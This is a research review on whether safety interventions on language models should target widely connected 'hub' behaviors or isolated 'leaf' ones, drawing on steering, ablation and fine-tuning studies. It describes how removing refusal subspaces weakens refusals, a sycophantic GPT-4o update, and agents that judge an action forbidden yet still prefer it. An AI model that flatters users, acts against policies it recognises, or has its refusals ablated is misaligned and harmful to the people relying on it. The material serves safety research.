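# Should safety interventions target upstream hub behaviors or isolated leaf behaviors?

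## Hub behaviors, leaf behaviors and the tradeoff between them

A large language model is a neural network that is trained on a very large body of text and writes replies to users. Researchers call the regular tendencies in its replies behaviors. For instance, a model may refuse certain requests, flatter its users, or go along with them when they are wrong. A safety intervention is a change to a model to make a harmful behavior rarer or a protective one more common.

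Changing one behavior often changes others, and how far the change spreads depends a good deal on which behavior the developer targets. Changing a hub (or upstream) behavior also changes many others, while a leaf (or isolated) behavior can change with almost no effect on the rest. The terms come from network diagrams, where a hub has many connections and a leaf sits at the end of a branch.

A developer who wants to reduce some kind of bad answer can often target either a hub or a leaf. Changing a hub can influence many behaviors at once but has wide side effects, while changing a leaf gives narrower control and leaves related failures in place. The better target depends partly on how behaviors are connected inside real models and partly on what people want those models to do.

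### Ways of changing a model

A model turns each word or word fragment in a prompt into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the old. These numbers are the model's activations. Many behaviors correspond, at least roughly, to a direction in the space of activations. To find the direction for flattery, a researcher averages the activations on texts that flatter and subtracts the average on texts that don't. The result points from less flattery toward more.

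Activation steering adds a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model runs. The new activation is h′ = h + αv, where h is the original activation at one layer, v is the direction and α is the strength. A negative α weakens the behavior. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so the developer can switch it off. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) notes that steering usually takes less data than further training and little compute to run.

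In ablation, a researcher removes the part of the activations that lies along a direction, or within a small set of directions (a subspace), to see how the model's output changes without it. Steering pushes a behavior up or down instead, and the two methods can lead to different conclusions about the same behavior.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen dataset. It changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine all of its computations, so the effect lasts and applies to every prompt, including prompts unlike those in the dataset. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), a typical case, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher rewrote the model's side of 1,617 real conversations in a warmer tone with the same content, then trained five models on the result.

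Unlearning aims to remove one piece of knowledge or one behavior from a trained model and keep the rest. Researchers write down a forget set, which holds what should go, and a retain set, which holds examples of what should stay. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) points out that the forget set is finite, while the things to preserve include everything else the model has learned, which nobody can list. Steering and fine-tuning have the same problem, because a developer can name the behavior to change but most of the behaviors that should survive have never been named.

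### The cross-effect matrix

To compare interventions, researchers need a record of how each one affects other behaviors. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measures 67 behaviors and records these effects in a table called a cross-effect matrix. Each row is a source, the behavior the researcher intervenes on, and each column is a target, a behavior whose change the researcher then measures. Each entry is the size of that change, positive if the target became stronger and negative if it became weaker. An entry is a self-effect if the source and target are the same behavior, and otherwise a cross-effect, which may be welcome or unwelcome.

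A hub is a behavior whose row has many large entries, and a leaf is one whose row has few. When Ong and colleagues steered Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, steering initiative had detectable effects on 36 other behaviors, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected only 9. The difference between hubs and leaves is one of degree, and it depends on how large an effect must be to count and how strongly the researcher steers. Even a leaf will probably affect many other behaviors if it is steered strongly enough.

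A behavior with a full column changes when anyone intervenes on almost any other behavior. This sensitivity makes it a good behavior to monitor, but a developer needs a behavior with a full row to have leverage over the rest. Sensitivity seems to matter a lot, since Ong and colleagues found that the size of a side effect depends mainly on the target. A behavior can also have both a full row and a full column. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2026) scores each behavior by adding up its effects on others and subtracting their effects on it, so a hub that is itself easy to disturb would score near zero despite being a hub.

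A behavior that sounds fundamental is not necessarily a hub. Spotting harmful intent had one of the emptier rows, even though much else in a safe model would seem to depend on it. Ong and colleagues also tried to predict side effects from the written descriptions of behaviors, but predictions based on similarity of wording had a rank correlation of only 0.07 to 0.10 with the measured effects (1 would be a perfect ordering and 0 no relation). The rows therefore have to be measured, and a row measured on one model with one method may not hold for another model or method.

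### The case for hubs

Failures often share a cause. A model that flatters, endorses false claims and abandons correct answers under pressure may do all three because, for example, it defers too readily to the user. Correcting each failure separately would leave that deference in place, and it would presumably cause another failure in a situation nobody thought to test. Reducing the deference itself would help there too. Targeting a hub behavior like this saves effort on known problems, but a developer could also fix those one at a time. The main advantage is that it can correct problems nobody has identified, which separate fixes can't be relied on to do.

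*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values and conduct Anthropic wants from its model, Claude, makes a similar argument about the choice between clear rules and good judgment. That choice differs slightly from the one between leaves and hubs, but much of the argument carries over. The document mostly favors judgment because rules don't cover every situation and can produce poor results when a model follows them rigidly, whereas judgment adapts to new cases.

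They also give a more unsettling reason, that a narrow change may not be possible. Their present understanding is that training Claude on even quite narrow behavior "often has broad effects on the model's understanding of who Claude is." Their example is a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, including unusual cases where this does the person no good. From this rule, Claude might learn that it is the kind of entity that protects itself before it helps anyone. If training works this way, a developer who targets a leaf may be changing a hub without knowing it, and would do better to choose the hub deliberately. Askell and colleagues present this as a working view about training specifically, and steering could well behave differently.

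### The case for leaves

Someone who tries to reduce only false agreement can predict the result and then check whether it happened. According to the constitution, clear rules have a similar advantage, because violations are easier to identify and the rules don't depend on trusting the good sense of whoever follows them. Anthropic adds in its blog post on the constitution that specific rules make a model's actions more testable, and it reserves such rules for a few especially high-stakes behaviors. The promised benefit of targeting a hub is fewer failures of kinds we did not think of, which is much harder to check because nobody can count those failures.

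Targeting leaf behaviors also helps preserve what already works. Developers spend months tuning a model before release, and most of what it does is roughly what they want. An intervention that changes thirty behaviors will therefore change many that were fine. Sharma and colleagues, whose ablation experiments suggest that some behaviors act as upstream control points, draw this lesson from their results. They urge particular caution with anything closely tied to the point at which the model settles on an answer, and they consider behaviors further downstream better suited to targeted changes.

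All of this assumes that leaf behaviors exist. The best evidence that some do comes from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025). The paper divides sycophancy, a model's tendency to please its user at the expense of accuracy, into flattery and false agreement, where the model repeats a user's mistaken claim although it gives the right answer to a neutral question. It also tracks genuine agreement with users who are right. Steering a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model toward false agreement raised that behavior by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over the layers tested, while the more affected of the other two behaviors moved by 1.0. The separation was less clean elsewhere. Steering flattery in a smaller Llama model changed flattery by 38.8 points and one of the other behaviors by 7.9.

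This is strong evidence that two behaviors with a common label can change independently. It is weaker evidence that either one is a leaf, because the matrix has only three columns and doesn't measure warmth, tact or anything else outside them. The main tests also raised false agreement from near zero, whereas a safety intervention would need to lower it from its level in ordinary use. A more general difficulty for the leaf position is that one test can confirm that false agreement fell, but confirming that nothing else changed takes as many tests as it would for a hub.

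### Putting a value on an intervention

A single formula can hold both arguments. Let D_ij be the change in behavior j when a developer intervenes on behavior i, which is just an entry of the cross-effect matrix. Let w_j be how much a one-unit increase in behavior j is worth: positive for a behavior people value, negative for a harmful one, zero for one that matters only through its effects on others. The value of the intervention is then

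V(i) = Σ_j w_j × D_ij

with the sum running over every behavior, including the one on which the developer intervened. A hub puts many sizable terms into this sum and a leaf puts in few. Nothing in the formula favors either one until somebody fills in the weights.

Suppose a developer wants to reduce false agreement and can either lower deference in general, which acts as a hub, or lower false agreement directly. Both interventions are set to cut false agreement by 0.5 points on some rating scale, because otherwise one could look broader simply because it was applied more strongly. Each unit of flattery or false agreement counts as a harm of 1, and each unit of warmth counts as a benefit of w. Deference itself has a weight of zero because it does harm only through what it leads to.

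| Intervention | Flattery | False agreement | Warmth | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower deference (hub) | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.7 | 1.1 − 0.7w |
| Lower false agreement (leaf) | −0.05 | −0.5 | −0.05 | 0.55 − 0.05w |

Flattery has a weight of −1 and falls by 0.6, so it adds 0.6 to the value of the hub, and false agreement adds another 0.5. The loss of warmth subtracts 0.7w. The hub is the better target when 1.1 − 0.7w is greater than 0.55 − 0.05w, which means w is below about 0.85. When w is above about 1.57, lowering the model's deference does more harm than good.

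Two developers with the same matrix can reasonably choose differently. For a coding assistant, where the value of warmth, w, might be 0.3, the hub yields 0.89 and the leaf about 0.54. For a service that offers emotional support, with w at 1.2, the hub yields 0.26 and the leaf 0.49. The formula treats each unit of warmth as equally valuable, which overstates the hub's value if people barely notice a small loss of warmth but mind a large one very much.

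The developer can also target more than one leaf. Suppose a second narrow intervention lowers flattery by 0.6 and the other two behaviors by 0.05 each. If the effects add up, the two leaf interventions together yield 1.2 − 0.1w, which beats the hub however much warmth is worth. Once every failure is on the list and has its own clean intervention, targeting the hub adds no benefit. The case for the hub therefore depends on failures missing from the list and on doubts about whether the effects add up.

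Those doubts have some basis. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more eager to please, to the point of validating users' doubts and fueling their anger. The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The changes weren't strictly leaf interventions, but they are a reason not to assume that effects measured one at a time will add up when interventions are combined.

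### When the effects are uncertain

Every entry in the example is a known number, but in practice each is an estimated average over many prompts. Braun, reviewing earlier tests of steering, notes that a direction that works on average often has no effect, or makes the behavior worse, on some prompts.

This sort of uncertainty does not by itself change the average result, only the spread. The value is a sum, so with fixed weights its expected value depends only on the expected entries. Suppose lowering deference reduces warmth by either 0.4 or 1.0 units with equal probability, an average of 0.7, and let w be 0.7. The hub is then worth either 0.82 or 0.40, for an average of 0.61. The leaf is worth about 0.52, so the hub is better on average but worse half the time.

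Whether that should worry the developer depends on whether it can change the intervention later. A company that runs the model on its own computers can try the hub intervention, keep it if it turns out well, and otherwise switch to the leaf. That policy averages about 0.67, better than either intervention alone, so in this case the uncertainty favors trying the hub. A developer who publishes the weights for anyone to download can't switch later and has more reason to prefer the leaf.

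The averages can also change with the wording of the prompts. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports on a steering direction that was meant to reduce sycophancy but turned out to capture agreement in general. With casually worded prompts, the unsteered model agreed sycophantically 93% of the time, and steering reduced its agreement with correct statements by just 3%. With neutral wording, the unsteered model agreed sycophantically only 5% of the time, yet steering reduced correct agreement by 30%. A developer who had filled in the matrix from casual prompts would have recorded only a tenth of the loss found with neutral ones.

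### When some behaviors go unmeasured

The sum should include every behavior the intervention affects, but developers can only add up the ones they test. If the example left out the warmth column, the hub would score 1.1 and the leaf 0.55, no matter how much anyone valued warmth.

This happens even when developers test carefully. Before releasing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI ran its usual evaluations, which generally looked good, and a small trial in which users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to decide on deployment tracked sycophancy. OpenAI began rolling the update back within days of the launch.

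Ibrahim and colleagues found the same kind of gap under controlled conditions. Their warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user had stated a false belief. On standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except for one small model that did worse on the knowledge test. Someone who looked only at those scores would have concluded that only the tone had changed. The result also suggests that the link between warmth and false agreement in the invented example exists in real models, although the study tested it in the other direction, by raising warmth and observing more false agreement. The effect of lowering deference on warmth is a separate entry in the matrix and cannot be inferred from this one.

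Missing columns can hide gains as well as losses. With w at 0.5, the hub is worth 0.75 and the leaf about 0.53. If lowering deference also cuts agreement with users who are right by 0.3, and that agreement is worth 1 per unit, the hub drops to 0.45 and loses. If it instead cuts readiness to go along with users' dangerous plans by 0.3, and that reduction is also worth 1 per unit, the hub rises to 1.05. Those who favor hubs expect more hidden gains, because behaviors that share a cause with known failures are likely to be failures too, while those who favor leaves expect more hidden losses, because most of what a well-tuned model does is worth keeping. Both expectations are reasonable, and finding out which holds for a given hub requires more columns.

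Leaves also have hidden entries, which are easier to overlook. Ong and colleagues could detect effects down to about 0.10 to 0.12 points on a four-point scale, and treated anything that failed their statistical test as zero. A row with 9 detectable effects among 66 other behaviors therefore has 57 entries recorded as zero. If each of the 57 moved by 0.05 in a random direction, with a weight of 1, the total would typically be nearly 0.4 in either direction, which is most of what the leaf in the example gained. If all 57 moved in an unwelcome direction, the loss would be 2.85, far more than either intervention was worth.

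## Ablation experiments on which behaviors influence others

Ablation is a fairly direct way to fill in a cross-effect matrix. Sharma and colleagues used it to study refusal in six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, two each from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. They sorted the requests a model should refuse into five categories: harmful (violence, illegal activity, dangerous content), copyright, sexual content, deceptive or malicious (phishing, scams, misinformation) and against policy (breaking a platform's rules). They then used each category in turn as the source.

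### How the ablation works

The method starts from matched pairs of prompts. GPT-4 and Gemini wrote 100 requests per category, and each request went into two prompts with different instructions. One instructs the model to be as helpful as possible and comply, the other to follow safety policies strictly. For each pair, the researchers take the activations at the end of each prompt, at one layer, and subtract:

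Δ = h(x⁺) − h(x⁻)

Here x⁺ is the prompt that encourages the behavior and x⁻ is the one that discourages it. The result is a contrast vector. Both prompts contain the same request, so most of the request's topic cancels out, and what remains relates to refusing or complying.

One category yields 60 contrast vectors for training, and the other 40 requests are used for tuning and testing. The researchers subtract the average vector from each contrast vector, then use principal component analysis to find the directions along which the results vary most. The category's subspace is the plane spanned by the top two directions. It covers only two of the 3,584 dimensions in Gemma-2-9B's activation space.

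To measure how strongly the model leans toward refusing, a third version of the prompt asks it to answer according to safety policies and to begin with the word REFUSE or COMPLY. The refusal margin is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two words:

μ = log P(REFUSE) − log P(COMPLY)

A positive margin means that REFUSE is more likely, and each extra unit multiplies the odds of refusing by about 2.7.

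For the ablation itself, the researchers work out how much of the current activation lies in the category's plane and take that part away. If the columns of B are two perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the plane, then BBᵀh is the part of h inside it, and the new activation is

h′ = h − αBBᵀh

Setting α to 1 removes that part completely. Each entry in the matrix is the average margin on held-out requests from the target category after the ablation, minus the average before it.

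Sharma and colleagues also wanted to explain the entries, and they used two geometric measures for this. One is the overlap between two categories' planes. All the categories share a general signal for refusing, which could make any two planes look alike, so the researchers first remove it. They pool the contrast vectors from every category, find the main directions of variation, and keep the two that correlate most strongly with the refusal margin. These two directions, V, span the decision subspace. Taking it out of the centered contrast vectors, stacked as the rows of a matrix, gives

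Δ⊥ = Δ(I − VVᵀ)

and a new plane for each category comes from what is left. Overlap then depends on the two principal angles between a pair of planes: θ₁, the smallest angle between any line in one plane and any line in the other, and θ₂, the angle between the lines perpendicular to those two within each plane. The measure is the average squared cosine:

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂) / 2

Identical planes score 1 and perpendicular planes score 0. Two planes that have one line in common and are otherwise perpendicular score 0.5.

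The other measure is decision coupling, the angle between a category's plane and the decision subspace. A small angle means the category lies close to the subspace that determines whether the model refuses or complies, so removing the category should disturb that choice for every kind of request.

### Which categories influence the others

In Gemma-2-9B, the against-policy and deceptive categories stand out as hubs. Removing the against-policy subspace lowered the refusal margin on the other four categories by 6.7 to 8.7 units, and removing the deceptive subspace lowered it by 7.0 to 7.9. A drop of 7 divides the odds of refusing by about 1,100. Removing the harmful subspace lowered the other margins by only 0.2 to 0.3. Removing against-policy lowered the margin on harmful requests by 6.71, while removing harmful lowered the margin on against-policy requests by 0.21, so the influence runs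 mostly one way.

Some ablations made the model refuse more. Removing the copyright subspace raised the other margins by about 3 units, and removing the sexual-content subspace raised them by 0.3 to 1.3. Sharma and colleagues suggest that these subspaces help the model tell disallowed requests from borderline ones, and that without them it defaults to refusing. Removing random two-dimensional planes had effects 147 to 319 times smaller than removing the learned ones.

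The hubs differ from model to model, though. The table gives results for the three smaller models at the eighth layer from the output. Each cell shows the average absolute change in the other four categories, followed by the smaller of the two angles to the decision subspace.

| Category removed | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against policy | 7.8 (49°) | 2.6 (6°) | 15.2 (65°) |
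| Deceptive or malicious | 7.4 (75°) | 3.8 (7°) | 0.5 (35°) |
| Copyright | 3.2 (37°) | 2.6 (10°) | 1.5 (72°) |
| Sexual content | 0.8 (80°) | 3.2 (6°) | 16.8 (56°) |
| Harmful | 0.3 (57°) | 3.3 (10°) | 0.2 (73°) |

Sexual content had little influence in Gemma but was the strongest hub in Mistral. Deceptive requests showed the reverse pattern. In Llama, the five categories had such similar influence that the distinction between hub and leaf hardly applies. Influence also varied by model when the researchers repeated the analysis on sycophancy, using statements about geography, history, mathematics, science and matters of opinion. The subspace for opinions had the strongest influence in Gemma and the weakest in Llama.

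### Overlap and closeness to the decision

Geometric overlap between behaviors only partly predicts the size of their cross-effects, so researchers still need to run every ablation. The correlation was about 0.35 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.21 in Gemma-3-27B, so overlap accounted for roughly 12% and 4% of the variation. In the smaller models, the correlation ranged from 0.16 to 0.43. Mistral-Small-24B showed a qualitatively different pattern. Overlap also can't explain why ablating A might affect B more than ablating B affects A, because overlap is symmetric.

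Decision coupling is supposed to supply the rest of the explanation. Sharma and colleagues report that strong effects occur mainly where overlap is high and the source lies close to the decision subspace, and when they combine many layers, Gemma and Llama do show larger effects at smaller angles. But the table above doesn't fit this very well. Deceptive requests act as a hub in Gemma despite lying 75 degrees from the decision subspace, and they have almost no influence in Mistral, where they are the closest category. On a second dataset, drawn from existing collections of harmful requests, non-violent crimes lay 10 degrees from the decision subspace in Gemma, but removing them moved other categories by less than 1 unit. Removing violence, which lay at 68 degrees, moved other categories by 2.5 to 2.9 units.

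The paper is inconsistent about the larger models. One passage in an appendix links larger angles to stronger effects, contrary to the main claim, while another links the strongest effects to small angles. Both measures may still help in deciding which ablations to run first, but neither is accurate enough to replace the ablations. In steering, the cosine similarity between two directions is also a poor predictor of side effects.

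### Are the isolated categories safer targets?

The experiments don't provide much support for Sharma and colleagues' advice to make targeted changes further downstream. The advice would be valuable if it worked, since developers would then know where to find leaf behaviors.

The ablations were not very selective. Averaged over the last twelve layers, removing a category's subspace changed its own margin by 4.06 units in Llama-3-8B, 5.03 in Gemma-2-9B and 3.11 in Mistral-7B. The average changes in other categories were 3.71, 4.73 and 2.99, or 91 to 96% as large. The most affected other category typically changed slightly more than the ablated one.

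No individual category in the three smaller models has both the large self-effect and the small cross-effects that a useful leaf needs. The harmful category in Gemma-2-9B looks most like a leaf because ablating it barely changed the other categories, with cross-effects of 0.21 to 0.34 units. But the ablation also barely changed refusal of harmful requests, with a self-effect of 0.47 units. The cross-effects were small because the ablation did little overall, and they were large relative to the self-effect.

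The effects may have spread across categories because the researchers removed the decision signal before measuring overlap, but not before ablating. The planes they ablated could still contain part of the general refusal signal, so removing any one of them could weaken or strengthen refusal in every category. This would explain why the values within each row are so similar. In Gemma, removing the deceptive subspace moved all five categories by between 7.0 and 7.9 units, which suggests that the topic of the request hardly mattered.

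An appendix partly tests what happens when the cleaned subspaces are ablated instead. It splits the cleaned subspace for deceptive requests into directions shared with sexual content and unshared directions. In Gemma, removing only the unshared directions moved the intended target by 1.14 units and another category by 1.19. At a tenth of the strength, the figures were 0.12 and 0.13, so a gentler ablation was no more selective. However, deceptive requests are one of Gemma's hubs, so this doesn't test a downstream category. Sharma and colleagues inferred their advice from the pattern of effects and never showed that intervening on a downstream subspace could change one category alone.

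The size of the subspace also matters. In Gemma, using one direction per category gave an average self-effect of 2.1 and an average cross-effect of 1.2. Two directions gave 4.3 and 3.8, and three gave 4.2 and 5.1. The researchers chose two because one had too little effect, but a developer who cares mainly about side effects might reasonably use a single direction.

The larger limitation is that all five categories are kinds of refusal. Every column in the matrix records the same choice between REFUSE and COMPLY, just on a different topic. A "hub" here might only be an effective place to control refusal in general. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) makes this reading more plausible, since it finds that a single direction is enough to control safety refusals and that several different directions work about equally well. Even five directions didn't reliably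 control refusals in other contexts, however. The sycophancy experiments likewise cover only sycophancy. Nobody removed refusal and then measured sycophancy, or the reverse, though a developer choosing between behaviors would most want that kind of result.

Whether different kinds of refusal look connected also depends on the method. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found directions for 11 kinds, including refusals of vague requests and of requests beyond the model's abilities. Most pairs of directions were clearly distinct. Yet steering Gemma-2-9B along any one of them raised refusal above 90% on both harmful and harmless prompts, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model phrased its refusal. Removing the direction for a single kind reversed at most 14% of refusals in a mixed pool, while removing a direction computed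 from all 11 kinds reversed 81%. Every kind of refusal therefore looks like a hub under steering, but most look isolated under ablation. The low figures for single directions are ambiguous in the same way as the result for Gemma's harmful category, because they could mean either that the behaviors are isolated leaves or that the ablation hardly works.

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) comes closest to testing the advice. It also used Gemma-2-9B, and compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions about the model itself, such as requests for its system prompt (the hidden instructions a developer gives it). Khindkar and Povarova used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of more specific features, and switched off the 250 features most closely tied to each kind of refusal. At layer 20 of 42,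 switching off the features for harmful requests cut refusals of those requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals of questions about the model at 100%. Switching off the features for questions about the model cut refusals of those questions to 35%, while refusals of harmful requests stayed at 95%.

Selective ablation therefore seems possible, at least for two largely unrelated kinds of refusal. The result was weaker for questions about the model. Most of the lost refusals became evasions, and a separate compliance rating rose by only 0.20 on a five-point scale, which could be chance. Each category had 20 test prompts or fewer. These ablations also weaken a protective behavior, which a safety team would not normally want to do.

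The separation also broke down closer to the output. At layer 31, switching off the harmful-request features raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.75 points and compliance with the other kind by 0.65, compared with 0.85 and 0.05 at layer 20. Khindkar and Povarova think late layers deal more with the language of refusing than with the reason for it, and the features they found at layer 31 concern apologies and warnings. "Downstream" in the advice refers to the order of influence, not to depth in the network, so a developer who took it to mean later layers would do worse.

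Depth can't fully explain the poor selectivity in Sharma and colleagues' results. The eighth layer from the output is near layer 34, but their ablations of Gemma were also unselective twenty layers from the output, where they changed the source by 2.25 units and the other categories by 2.31. The finer features probably improved selectivity, and so did the choice of two kinds of refusal with less in common.

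### Does a safety judgment control what the model does?

The refusal margin measures a word in the model's output, and the experiments above rest on the unstated assumption that the model's actions match that word. In a conversation this is mostly harmless, because a model that writes REFUSE and then declines has nothing more to do. The assumption matters more for agents, which use tools and issue commands, because an agent may judge an action unsafe in one step and choose what to do in another. If the judgment is upstream of the choice, then judgment is a hub worth targeting, because improving it should improve actions of every kind.

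Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, tested this on Qwen3-32B, Gemma3-27B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. They wrote 240 simulated workplace scenarios in which a tool call would work but a stated policy might forbid it. Each scenario had two forms. One asked the model whether to ALLOW or BLOCK the action, and the other asked it to choose its next action from a list. In 16 of the 60 held-out scenarios with a forbidden action, Qwen correctly judged that the action should be blocked but still preferred it. Mistral did so in 35 and Gemma in all 60.

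The model's activations still held most of the information about whether a case was safe when it chose an action, which suggests that it hadn't lost track of the danger by then. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to tell safe cases from unsafe ones while the model was judging, then applied it unchanged while the model was choosing an action. Given one safe and one unsafe case, the probe would rank them correctly 76 to 88% of the time at the best layer, compared with 50% for guessing.

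They then looked for directions in the activations that control each step. For the judgment, they calculated which small change would most strongly favor BLOCK over ALLOW, averaged over the training scenarios. For the action, they did the same for the change that would most reduce the preference for the forbidden tool call. Pushing along the judgment direction reliably moved judgments toward BLOCK, but its effect on actions was only 2.1% of the action direction's effect in Qwen, 3.6% in Gemma and 1.0% in Mistral.

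This might only show that the two prompts put the model in different states, so Chen and colleagues put both steps into a single text, with the verdict BLOCK on a line before the request for a final action. Pushing along the judgment direction just before the verdict raised the margin for BLOCK by 4.2 units in Qwen, 18.7 in Gemma and 6.0 in Mistral, but it changed the later preference among actions no more than a random push of the same size did. Pushing along the action direction at the later step still changed that preference.

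The word BLOCK was in the text whatever the researchers did to the activations, so a stronger judgment could not change the verdict that the model later read. The design therefore left out an important route from judgment to action. When the researchers wrote the verdict into the prompt, using BLOCK rather than ALLOW shifted preferences away from the forbidden action by 0.10 to 0.15 units, roughly as much as the action direction does. In another test, they replaced the activations behind the judgment with those from a matching scenario where the policy differed. In Mistral, 10 of 120 replacements flipped the verdict, and the preferred action shifted by 0.13 units in those cases but hardly moved in the others.

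So the written verdict is upstream of the action, but the internal state that produced it mostly isn't, possibly because the whole scenario is still in the model's context when it chooses. The model can then work out its preference again from the text, including the verdict, without reusing the earlier computation. This suggests that training a model to recognize unsafe actions may do little to improve its conduct unless it also has to write down its verdict before acting. Even then the benefit is uncertain, because the study measured shifts in preference among listed options, not how often a written BLOCK stops the action. The finding is consistent with Ong and colleagues' result in a much smaller model, where steering the detection of harmful intent affected few other behaviors.

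Intervening on a model's actions can also make its judgments worse. In Gemma, pushing the model away from forbidden actions moved its stated judgments toward ALLOW in all 60 cases, by 4.4 units at one layer and 8.6 at another. A developer who intervened directly on the action would get a model that behaves better but judges worse, which is a problem if a monitoring system relies on those judgments. Mistral's judgments mostly moved toward BLOCK instead, and Qwen's barely moved.

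In ordinary conversation, recognizing harm appears to have more influence. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) steered models to interpret ambiguous requests as harmful. Qwen2.5 and Mistral refused in more than 93% of the cases where they took the harmful reading. But the link depends on later parts of the model, because even very strong recognition produced no refusals without the components that encode refusal. *SafeDepth* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models that spend more computation on some words than on others. A probe at layer 16 strongly identified certain prompts as harmful, but a single later decision about which computations to run still reversed the outcome.

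Ablating weights instead of activations also separates recognizing harmful requests from answering them. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for weights that help a model write harmful answers but matter little for harmless tasks, and set them to zero. Removing at most one weight in 100,000 sharply reduced harmful answers, even under attacks that normally get past a model's refusals. Removing weights found from malware requests alone also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The models could still recognize harmful requests and explain their risks.

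That makes the ability to write harmful answers a hub among types of harm, but fairly isolated from most other abilities. This is close to ideal for a safety intervention, since the side effects are mainly on behaviors the developer also wants to reduce. However, the models also became more cautious, refused more harmless questions about personal finance, and lost some ability to follow instructions. The separation from other abilities was much clearer in models that had already gone through safety training, so the method may not work as well at an earlier stage.

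### Directions that start out separate

Even a direction that looks separate from a hub may not stay separate. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, examined this in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 11 categories of harm such as malware, fraud and adult content. For each category they wrote 100 pairs of similar prompts, one harmful and one harmless, and averaged the difference in activations to get a harm direction v. Pairs drawn from all the categories gave a direction for harm in general, g, which they scaled to length 1. They then subtracted whatever the category direction had in common with the general one:

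r = v − (v · g)g

The dot product v · g is the length of v along g, so the remainder r, the category residual, is exactly perpendicular to general harm at that layer. If perpendicular directions were independent, adding r to the activations should make the model treat a request as more like, for example, malware or fraud without making it seem more harmful.

That is roughly what happened for some categories, but for others, especially hate and harassment and adult content, adding the residual to harmless requests made models judge them harmful much more often. The categories ranked in nearly the same order in all three models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97. Refusals tracked these judgments less consistently. In Qwen, the residual for hate and harassment raised judgments of harm by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1.0% of the requests, while the residual for illegal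 activity raised judgments of harm by just 5.1 points and made it refuse 7.1%.

This seems to conflict with the 93% refusal rate in *Knowing without Acting*, which also used a Qwen2.5 model. The difference may arise because Park and colleagues removed the general harm signal from their directions, and that signal could be what reliably triggers refusal. They also used plainly harmless requests, while those in *Knowing without Acting* were ambiguous.

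They also added a residual at one layer and measured how closely the activations at all later layers aligned with the general harm direction. For most categories, this moved the activations toward that direction, and by more than adding random vectors that were also perpendicular to it. The effect usually peaked when the residual was added in the middle or later layers, and it grew with the size of the residual. The largest residual was 60% as long as the activation itself, so a mild intervention might have a much smaller effect.

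An intervention that starts out separate from a hub can therefore end up affecting it. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same kind of interaction by ablation. Removing either of two perpendicular refusal directions changed how strongly the other appeared in the model's activations. The paper proposes a stricter test, representational independence, which two directions pass only if removing either one leaves the other's presence unchanged throughout the network. Methods that keep steering narrow by making it perpendicular to protected behaviors need this kind of test, because being perpendicular at the intervention layer doesn't guarantee much about later layers.

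## Measured side effects of steering across many behaviors

Steering experiments cover a much wider range of behaviors than the ablations of refusal and sycophancy. Ong and colleagues steered three models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, to build their 67-behavior matrices. The behaviors span general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety, so a single row can show whether a change in refusal also affects empathy or the use of examples.

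### Building the matrix

For each behavior, the researchers wrote about 50 pairs of prompts, one expressing the behavior and one suppressing it. They computed a steering direction from these pairs and added it at one layer near the middle of the model. A behavior could serve as a source only if steering reliably changed its own score in the intended direction, which left 52 sources in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen. The remaining behaviors stayed in the matrix as targets, but the experiments don't show whether they are hubs or leaves.

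A side effect can only appear if the prompt gives the model a chance to show it. A request to fix a bug, for instance, reveals little about a model's empathy. The researchers therefore used six sets of 16 prompts: ambiguous requests, coding tasks, questions about a document, messages from upset users, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests.

They steered each source at five strengths, from suppression to amplification. They made the range as wide as they could while keeping the text coherent, which they checked with limits on repetition and perplexity (how improbable the text is under the unsteered model). These limits matter because strong steering damages almost everything. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors at a wide range of strengths. The relevance of its answers averaged 44 on a 100-point scale, compared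 with about 80 when they prompted models to show the behavior instead.

With four replies per prompt at each strength, Ong and colleagues needed about 128,000 replies per model. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, acted as judge and scored every reply on all 67 behaviors, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt, the researchers fitted a straight line to the scores for behavior j as the strength of steering on behavior i increased. The matrix entry M_ij is the average slope of these lines, and the reported effect is

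Δ_ij = w_i × M_ij

where w_i is the width of the range of strengths for source i. The effect is therefore the change in score between the strongest suppression and the strongest amplification. A developer who only amplifies the behavior, starting from the unsteered model, should expect about half as much.

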